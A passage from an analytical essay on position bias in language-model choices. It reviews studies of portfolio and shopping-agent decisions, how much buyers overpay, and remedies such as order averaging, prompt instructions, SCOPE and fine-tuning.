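The three sums don't show how wide the range is where order decides the choice. It could begin anywhere between 1,000 and 3,000 dollars and end anywhere between 3,000 and 10,000. The range probably has some width, because if GPT-4o valued the car at one exact sum, the researchers would have been very lucky to hit it with a round number.

GPT-4o can't be truly indifferent across such a range. Suppose it also answered "A" in both orders when the sum was 3,500 dollars. If those answers showed indifference, the car would be worth both 3,000 and 3,500 dollars to the model, although it would presumably take 3,500 dollars over 3,000. A trader could exploit this. If the model holds 3,500 dollars, the trader lists the car first and the 3,500 dollars second, and the model takes the car. The trader then lists 3,000 dollars first and the car second, and the model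 takes the money, losing 500 dollars over two voluntary trades.

Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. Buchanan and Foster tested for circular preferences and found few. But they used log-odds already corrected with the mirror, so their test can't detect a cycle that someone creates by changing the order.

Both readings predict that averaging over the two orders improves predictions, so the improvement doesn't show which reading is right either. Suppose a model prefers one option by 0.5 log-odds and favors the first slot by 1.4. At a temperature near zero, it answers "A" in both orders. Averaging removes the effect of the slot, which helps the predictions, but it also records an even split for a pair on which the model has a preference.

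A sharper test would compare the log-odds of "A" in the two orders. They would be equal if the model is indifferent, but higher with the preferred option first if position is overriding a preference. The portfolio scores suggest the second case, since an average preference of 1.8 log-odds remained on iso-utility menus after the correction. That average includes pairs that position did not decide, so the test would have to be run only on the pairs that it did.

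The experimenter could also let the model report indifference by adding "either" as a third answer. If always choosing A reflects indifference, the model should switch to "either" on those pairs and keep its other choices. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a related experiment in which people could choose several options at once. The rules penalised including an inferior option, and made choosing everything worthwhile only for someone who was indifferent. In one group, 83 percent of subjects had at least one tie between options, and the average was more than three.

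### Whose tie is it?

Even if position only breaks ties for the model, the user may not be indifferent between the options. It isn't clear that the model has anything to lose from a choice. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. A single ranking per model predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Texts written for an outcome the model had ranked high beat texts written for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A consistent ranking in forced choices is therefore weak evidence that the model has a stake in the result, whereas the person who pays or invests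 does have one.

Llama 3.1 70B values the two portfolios in one iso-utility pair from the portfolio grid about equally. One has an expected return of 14 percent and a standard deviation of 40 percent, and the other has 10 and 30 percent. Llama picks whichever comes first, and by its own valuation, this loses nothing. But if the money belonged to an investor as cautious as Ministral 3 8B, the most risk-averse of the twelve models, the order would matter. By the risk formula from the portfolio experiment, this investor would need about 9 points of extra return to accept the riskier portfolio and would get 4. If that portfolio came first, the investor would be worse off by the equivalent of about 5 points of yearly return.

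Position overrides a model's preference only when that preference is smaller than the position premium. Measured by the model's own values, the loss from one unfavorable ordering of the options is therefore at most that premium, which is 3.6 points of return for Llama 3.1 70B. This limit does not apply to a user whose attitude to risk differs from the model's.

### The price of first place

Products that differ only in price remove this difficulty, because every buyer prefers to pay less for the same thing. The audit by Buecheler and colleagues includes such a test. Its main part has 113,472 trials with seven language models, on headphones and coffee machines. In these trials, the product with the selling line becomes up to 26 percent more expensive than its match.

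GPT-4o chose the first product 56.3 percent of the time overall and about 65 percent of the time with a weak selling line. These totals cover only that model and average over all price steps. At the higher steps, a large price difference often decides the choice in either order, which may be why the lean towards the first product looks modest.

A separate control, not included in the 113,472 trials, has no selling lines. The model sees two products that are identical except, in some trials, for their price, and it sees them in both orders. When the prices were equal, all seven models almost always chose the first product. Buecheler and colleagues then looked for the price of first place, which is the premium at which a model chooses the more expensive product only half the time when it is listed first. The other columns of the table show how often the model bought the more expensive product,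 with both orders pooled.

| Model | Price of first place | Dearer product chosen at +2% | At +5% | At +10% | At +30% | At +80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 8% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% | 24% | 38% | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 30% | 18% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% | 47% | 47% | 35% | 19% | 21% |
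| Nova Micro (Amazon) | at least 80% | 38% | 37% | 44% | 50% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | at least 80% | 50% | 49% | 50% | 44% | 42% |

A model that chose only by position would choose each product 50 percent of the time, whatever the price difference. Llama 3.1 8B comes close to this even when one product costs 80 percent more than an otherwise identical one.

Position largely just breaks ties for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They take the first product when the two are equivalent, but a price difference of 2 percent is nearly always enough to change their choice. The exact price differences at which they switch are interpolated. GPT-4o always takes the first product at equal prices and almost never takes it when it costs 2 percent more, so its true threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent.

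The 1.9 percent estimate for Haiku is less reliable. Haiku buys the more expensive product 24 percent of the time at a 2 percent premium and 38 percent of the time at a 5 percent premium. The estimate uses the first point at which the first-listed product's share falls below half, and its confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 11.0 percent.

The last three models in the table often choose by position even though price is a clear reason for them to prefer one product. All seven models answered with a single word, "Left" or "Right", so these results don't cover models that compare the prices in writing before answering.

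### When a selling line competes with the price

In the same audit, order does matter to GPT-4o once the products differ in two respects, even though the price of first place was only 1 percent. The next table gives the premium that a selling line is worth on headphones when the product with the line comes first and when it comes second. It includes Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Buecheler and colleagues tested Jev separately, with the same products and prompts.

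| Selling line | GPT-4o, first | GPT-4o, second | Jev, first | Jev, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 7.1% | 0 or less | 1.0% | 0 or less |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 16.2% | 10.1% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 22.8% | 20.4% | at least 26% | 4.2% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 1.1% |

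Suppose two pairs of headphones are identical except that audio experts recommend one, which costs 20 percent more. GPT-4o would usually buy the recommended pair if it were listed first, and the cheaper pair if the recommended one were listed second. The products are not tied in the ordinary sense, since they differ in both recommendation and price, but those differences nearly balance for the model, so the order usually decides which pair it buys.

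The same pattern is stronger in Jev. When the products are identical, being in the first slot is also worth about 1 percent of the price, but the strongest sales claim is worth at least 26 percent in the first slot and 4.2 percent in the second.

Being listed first matters more here because a selling line makes the model less sensitive to price. In the control without selling lines, each percentage point of extra price lowered GPT-4o's log-odds of choosing the more expensive product by about 1.1. With the claim about 10,000 customers, the drop was about 0.3. The same position effect therefore offsets a larger price difference. A test on identical products underestimates the effect in an ordinary shop, where products differ in more than price.

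The buyer's loss is less clear in these cases, because a true expert recommendation carries information and some buyers would pay 20 percent more for it. But its value to a buyer doesn't depend on whether it appears on the left or the right, so a model that switches products when the order changes has bought the wrong one for that buyer in one of the two orders.

### What the buyer overpays

The loss is easiest to calculate when the products are equally good. Suppose two such products cost 100 and 104 dollars, the shop lists the dearer one first, and the model buys it 65 percent of the time. The average overpayment is

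0.65 × 4 dollars = 2.60 dollars

or 2.6 percent of the lower price. A model that tossed a coin would overpay by 2.00 dollars, so 0.60 dollars of the loss comes from the lean towards first place. The rest comes from the model's failure to take the cheaper product when nothing else separates the two.

This is only an illustration, because Buecheler and colleagues did not observe the 65 percent at a price difference of 4 percent. That figure comes from GPT-4o, which would do far better with identical products, as the control shows. GPT-4o mini comes closer to the example. At a premium of 5 percent, it bought the more expensive product in 47 percent of trials across both orders. Because first place offsets a 14 percent price difference in its choices, it must have bought the more expensive product in more than half of the trials where that product came first, and in at most 94 percent of them.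 Its average overpayment in that order was therefore between 2.5 and 4.7 percent of the price.

At a premium of 10 percent, the same reasoning gives an overpayment of 5 to 7 percent when the more expensive product always comes first, and 3.5 percent when the order is random. A shop that controls the order can earn an extra 1.5 to 3.5 percent on every such purchase without making false claims or hiding fees.

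The shop can do this repeatedly because the model always favours the same slot. Over 10,000 purchases, the 2.60 dollars in the example add up to 26,000 dollars. A few trial prompts with two copies of one product are enough to find out which slot a model favours. Buecheler and colleagues point out that order differs from a selling line because the platform controls it and the seller usually does not. A seller who can pay for placement, or who lists two versions of the same product in a chosen order, could still exploit the order.

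Showing the products as a picture can make the loss much larger. In another side experiment, a vision model given both product cards in one screenshot chose the first product in every trial when prices were equal.

| Price premium on one product | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First product chosen | 100% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 81% | 82% | 78% |

If the order was balanced, as in the rest of the audit, the more expensive product came first in half of the trials. The model chose the first product 78 percent of the time overall. Even if it always did so when the cheaper product came first, it must have chosen the more expensive one at least 56 percent of the time when that one came first. At a premium of 30 percent, the buyer would overpay in those trials by an average of at least about 17 percent of the lower price. Part of this may be because the more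 expensive product had a slightly more attractive image, since the experiment was meant to put a price on a better product picture.

### The models that the experimenters leave out

Buecheler and colleagues leave Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always took the first product, out of their comparisons between models. That makes sense for estimating the price value of selling lines, since the model doesn't respond to price, but it also excludes one of the models that harm their buyers most.

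*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* also left out its smaller models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Claude Haiku), partly because of their order bias. The rooms they chose between cost from 1,600 to 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night, and some of the fitted curves implied that a higher price made a room more attractive. The remaining models therefore give too favourable a picture of AI shoppers, particularly of the small, cheap models that a business might use for routine purchases.

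Neither study provides a way to predict which models will behave this way. Llama 3.1 8B split its choices between two identical portfolios about 58 to 42, the most even split of any model in the portfolio experiment. But when choosing between two identical pairs of headphones, it took the first almost every time.

### Where the effect is largest and where it costs most

Position changes the most choices when options are tied, and for the steadiest models it does little more than break ties between identical goods. But the number of changed choices is a poor measure of how much the buyer loses. At an exact tie, the order decides the choice and the buyer loses nothing. When one product is far better, choosing the worse one would lose the buyer a lot, but most models no longer follow the order. The loss is greatest in between, where the options differ enough to matter but not enough to outweigh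 the effect of position.

Claude Haiku 4.5's purchases in the price control follow this curve. With the order balanced, its average overpayment was zero at equal prices, 0.5 percent of the price at a 2 percent premium, 1.9 percent at a 5 percent premium, 1.8 percent at a 10 percent premium, and zero again at a 30 percent premium. GPT-4o mini's overpayment was still rising at an 80 percent premium, where it reached about 17 percent of the lower price.

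The rival reading is therefore right that position does more than break ties. On menus that trade return against risk, position decided 14 percent of the portfolio pairs, so the order changed how much risk the user took on. The stronger form of that reading, that position regularly outweighs content, holds only for some models and formats, such as Llama 3.1 8B in the shop or the vision model with its screenshots. Most of the other results are consistent with a limited position effect, worth about 1 to 14 percent of the price of identical products. The effect was larger when the products gave the model more to weigh.

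## What removes the effect, and what only hides it?

Further training comes closest to removing the effect, but the evidence comes from one small model choosing between portfolios. Telling a model to ignore position helps only a little. Averaging answers over several orders keeps any single order from deciding the result, but each answer still depends on the order. Reasoning before answering helps some models with some choices.

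### Telling the model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried the instruction in their mock store. In two extra sentences in the prompt, they told the agent to ignore a product's position and judge only the title, price, ratings, number of reviews and perhaps tags. In another version, they also told it that the user was price sensitive. The table, calculated from their September 2025 estimates, shows the price increase that would cancel the top row's advantage over the bottom row.

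| Model | Default prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position", price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The instruction alone left most of the effect in place for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. In log-odds, the advantage of the top row fell from 1.250 to 1.039 for Claude, from 1.076 to 0.977 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.659 to 0.420 for Gemini. By Allouah and colleagues' figures, Claude's decline is about three times its standard error, although they call only Gemini's significant. GPT-4.1's decline could be chance. For Gemini, the instruction roughly halved the penalty on the second column, but the third column's lead over the fourth grew from 0.092 to 0.297.

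When the same products were presented as a plain list, the instruction may have strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the first one. If all eight products were identical, the estimates imply that the model would choose the first 30 percent of the time with the default prompt and 35 percent with the instruction. The share rises because the instruction reduced the estimated advantage of the positions just after the first more than that of the first itself. GPT-4.1's share for the first product would fall from 27 to 24 percent.

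Telling the models that the user was price sensitive did far more, mainly because they then responded three to six times as strongly to price, which gave them a clear reason to prefer one product. But it also changed what they bought. The weight on ratings fell by more than half for Claude Sonnet 4 and by three quarters for Gemini, so the remedy suits only shoppers who care that much about price.

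A general warning against bias can do harm. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, tested one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, using 500 common-sense questions, each asked five times. The model answered 337 questions correctly all five times without the warning, but only 132 with it. The five prompts for each question were identical, so the drop shows that the warning made the answers less consistent, but it is little evidence about the effect of order.

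### Averaging over orders

With two options, averaging takes two queries, one in each order. The experimenter adds up the probability each option received and takes the option with the larger total. With a closed model, the experimenter counts replies instead of adding probabilities.

Longer lists leave a choice between cost and balance. Eight products have 40,320 possible orders, which nobody will run for one purchase. Two cheaper schemes work as follows for eight identical products in a list, according to the estimates by Allouah and colleagues for the default prompt:

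| Orders averaged | Queries | Share of the product that starts in first place, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 30% | 27% |
| The list forwards and backwards | 2 | 17% | 18% |
| All eight rotations | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

With eight products, an even split gives each one 12.5 percent. Querying the model with two orders removes most of the advantage a product gets from its position, and using all eight rotations removes the rest, provided that each position has the same effect on every product. An experimenter who needs 20 replies per order to estimate a share would send 160 requests for the eight rotations instead of 20 for a single order.

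An experimenter using random orders can stop after any number of them. Over many draws they balance everything, including which products are next to each other, but a small sample is uneven. With eight products in eight random orders, a given product has a 34 percent chance of never coming first and a 26 percent chance of coming first at least twice.

Rotating the options doesn't balance which ones appear next to each other. When the number of options is even, a different set with the same number of orders does. With four options, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB put every option in every position once and directly before every other option once.

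However the orders are chosen, the result describes how the model chooses when the order is balanced, which is not the same as its preference without any position effect. If being listed first helps one product more than another, the product it helps more keeps that advantage in the average. Suppose a model values X and Y equally, but being listed first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing X and only 0.5 to those of choosing Y. The model would then choose X 88 percent of the time when X is listed first and 38 percent when it is listed second, or 63 percent on average.

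### Extra orders or extra precision

Each extra option order requires another pass through the model. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared these extra passes with numerical precision, the number of bits that store each of a model's weights. Using fewer bits reduces the computing resources needed for each pass but makes the weights less precise. They simulated the rounding on two very small Alibaba models, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B, and gave each model 1,200 four-option test questions. They read the answer from the scores of the four letters, without any reasoning, and measured resource use by the amount of weight data the computer has to read.

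| Setting | Cost (one 16-bit pass = 1) | Accuracy, 0.6B | Accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, one order | 1.00 | 49.4% | 67.4% |
| 6 bits, one order | 0.39 | 51.2% | 68.3% |
| 6 bits, two rotations | 0.78 | 53.6% | 70.6% |
| 6 bits, four rotations | 1.56 | 55.9% | 72.0% |
| 4 bits, four rotations | 1.06 | 47.8% | 66.8% |

Extra orders were the better use of the budget as long as rounding had not damaged the model, so Khan and colleagues recommend 6-bit weights and up to four orders. At 3 bits, both models answered at about chance level, and averaging could not help because almost no content signal was left to recover.

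One of their examples shows how the method of combining answers can matter. The question asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure, and the right answer is flashlights and extra batteries. The 4-bit version of the smaller model answered "A" in all four rotations, so each option got one vote, and someone who saw only the letters couldn't tell which option the model preferred. Averaging the probabilities still put the flashlights first, at 0.38 against 0.24 for the runner-up. Across all questions, though, votes and probabilities gave about the same accuracy.

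Khan and colleagues also tested whether four rotations are enough by averaging over the rotations of the original list and comparing the result with the same average for the reversed list. At 16 bits, the chosen answer still differed on 19 percent of the questions for the 0.6B model and 15 percent for the 1.7B model. Single orders gave 42 and 28 percent, so averaging removed about half of the changes. Fewer changes do not necessarily mean more correct answers, because averaging an order with its reversal can reduce changes partly by settling on the same wrong option, according to a finding by Ok and colleagues that Khan and colleagues cite.

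All of these were test questions. Accuracy can't improve in a choice between a safe and a risky portfolio, because neither answer is wrong. The drop in changed answers may carry over to such choices, but probably not at the same size, because the size depends on how often the model only slightly prefers one option.

### Moving the right answer

Jeong and colleagues also designed a remedy that changes the test. They first send the model thousands of prompts with meaningless options, such as random strings of letters, and record how often it picks each slot. Then they place the correct answer most often in the slots that the model picks least. If p₁ to pₙ are the measured shares, the correct answer goes into slot i with probability

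qᵢ = (1/pᵢ) / (1/p₁ + ... + 1/pₙ)

They also tend to place the most similar wrong answer far from the right one, and they remove the labels.

If a model picks the first of two slots 80 percent of the time, SCOPE puts the correct answer first only 20 percent of the time. A model that answers by position alone is then right in 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 percent of cases. Jeong and colleagues prove that this share can never exceed chance, and they present this as the advantage of their method. But ordinary balanced placement keeps such a model at exactly chance, whereas under SCOPE a model with a strong position habit scores below one that guesses at random.

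In the paper's table for the 500 common-sense questions, SCOPE raised the number that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly all five times from 337 to 398, but it also raised the number answered wrongly all five times from 34 to 59. With a majority vote over ten random shuffles, the model got 389 questions right every time and 33 wrong every time. The paper's text ranks the vote lower than these counts imply.

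None of this transfers to gambles or portfolios, because the right answer must be known before the method can position it. The method also assumes that a bias measured on meaningless options holds for real ones. In the portfolio experiment, the premium on identical options poorly predicted the premium on different ones.

A side experiment in the same paper shows that an even spread of answers across the slots is weak evidence that the effect is gone. Claude 3 Haiku spread its choices most evenly when Jeong and colleagues both hid the labels and shuffled the options, but its accuracy on the MMLU exam then fell from 67.6 to 23.8 percent, about what guessing among four options yields. They conclude that the model had relied on shortcuts. But accuracy was still 67.1 percent when they only hid the labels and 64.6 percent when they only shuffled the options, so a fault in matching unlabelled answers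 to shuffled options is at least as likely an explanation.

### Training the model to treat both orders alike

Buchanan and Foster changed the weights of Llama 3.1 8B. Their main aim was to give the model a prescribed attitude to risk, in one version almost neutral and in the other more averse. Training lowers a number called the loss, and the main part of their loss measures how far the model's log-odds for "A" are from a target that follows from the two portfolios. They added several further terms, two of which penalise position effects:

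placebo term = average of ρ(g) over menus that list the same portfolio twice

mirror term = average of ρ(g + g′) over mirrored pairs

Here g is the log-odds of "A" in one order, and g′ is the same quantity after the portfolios swap places. The function ρ(r) is r²/2 when |r| ≤ 1 and |r| − 1/2 otherwise. The sum g + g′ is twice the position premium, however strongly the model prefers one of the portfolios. A premium of 1.4 gives a penalty of ρ(1.4) = 0.9 on a placebo menu and ρ(2.8) = 2.3 on a mirrored pair. In the loss, the placebo term has a tenth of the main term's weight, and the mirror term has a fifth.

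The two terms would not be enough by themselves, because a model that gave "A" and "B" even odds on every menu would incur no penalty under either. Some other part of the loss has to supply a preference. In this experiment the prescribed risk attitude did so, so whoever trains the model this way also decides how cautious it will be.

The next table gives the placebo index, where 1 means an even split between two identical portfolios.

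| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Placebo index |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.836 |
| Low risk aversion, earlier training objective | 0.606 |
| Low risk aversion, with the new terms | 0.994 |
| Higher risk aversion, earlier training objective | 0.997 |
| Higher risk aversion, with the new terms | 0.987 |

In the model with low risk aversion, the share of choices going to the first option fell from 57.3 percent under one objective to 49.9 percent under the other, and the remaining premium was indistinguishable from zero. The improvement over the untrained model is smaller, because the earlier training had increased the bias toward the first option.

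The improvement can't all be attributed to the new terms, because Buchanan and Foster also enlarged the set of training menus and raised the scale of the target log-odds. Those targets had been so small at low risk aversion that, by their account, positional differences obscured the training signal. The earlier objective had also treated the model's original position premium as a fixed offset, so it did not train the model to remove that premium. At the higher risk aversion, that objective had already produced a nearly perfect index without the new terms. A run that changed only those terms would show what they contribute.

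There was a small cost. In the more risk-averse model, five of 120 triads of portfolios became circular.

Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models on portfolio menus held out of training, but the task was the same kind of choice with a single letter as the answer. The result shows that a strong order effect is not a fixed property of this small model, but not whether the training would carry over to products, longer lists or a model that reasons first. Users of closed models also can't apply this kind of loss, since they have no access to the weights.

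### What an agent that buys once can do

An experimenter can ask the same question with the options in eight different orders and combine the answers afterwards, because no single answer commits them to a choice. A shopping agent buys one product, so it has to do any balancing across orders before the purchase.

Shuffling the products before the model sees them costs nothing. The order still affects the model's choice as much as before, but the shop no longer controls which product benefits. An agent that works from screenshots would first have to copy the listings into text, which would lose the pictures.

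The agent could also ask twice, in opposite orders, and buy only if both answers name the same product. If the answers differ, it has found a choice that the order can decide. What it does next determines whether the second query was worth anything. Suppose it tosses a coin. If p is the chance that it names X when X comes first and q the chance when X comes second, it buys X with probability

p × q + ½ × [p × (1 − q) + q × (1 − p)] = (p + q) / 2

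which is exactly the rate for a single query in random order. The second query pays off only if the agent settles a reversal by something that matters to the buyer, such as the lower price or a question to the user.

In the price control by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose between two otherwise identical products, one of which cost 10 percent more. It bought the more expensive product in 35 percent of trials overall and at least half the time when that product came first, so it bought it at most 20 percent of the time when it came second. If the answers in the two orders are independent, both would name the more expensive product at most 10 percent of the time. An agent that asked in both orders and bought the cheaper product whenever the answers differed would then overpay by at most 1 percent on average, compared with 3.5 percent for a single query in random order.

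A reversal indicates a near-tie only if the model otherwise responds to the options' content. Llama 3.1 8B reverses on identical products even when one costs 80 percent more, so treating its reversals as ties would be a mistake. Reversals also occur by chance, so an agent would need several replies per order to tell a real reversal from noise. Under this rule, a portfolio adviser built on the seven open-weight models would have to go back to the investor on about one tradeoff pair in seven.

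With eight products, an agent could ask once with the list in its original order and once with it reversed. If the answers differ, it could compare the two chosen products in both orders, for at most four queries in total. This would miss a good product that is in the middle of the list both times.

Neither mock-store experiment tested an agent that asks twice. The nearest evidence comes from Khan and colleagues, who checked whether agreement among the four rotations predicts a correct answer. They paired questions that the 16-bit model had answered correctly with questions that it had not, and measured how often the correctly answered one showed more agreement, counting ties as half. The result was 70 percent for the smaller model and 80 percent for the larger. The model's own probability for its answer in a single order did almost as well, at 69 and 78 percent. The extra queries would therefore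 add little as a warning sign for an agent that can read those probabilities, but an agent that sees only the replies would have to rely on agreement. Khan and colleagues did not test a rule that acts on this signal.
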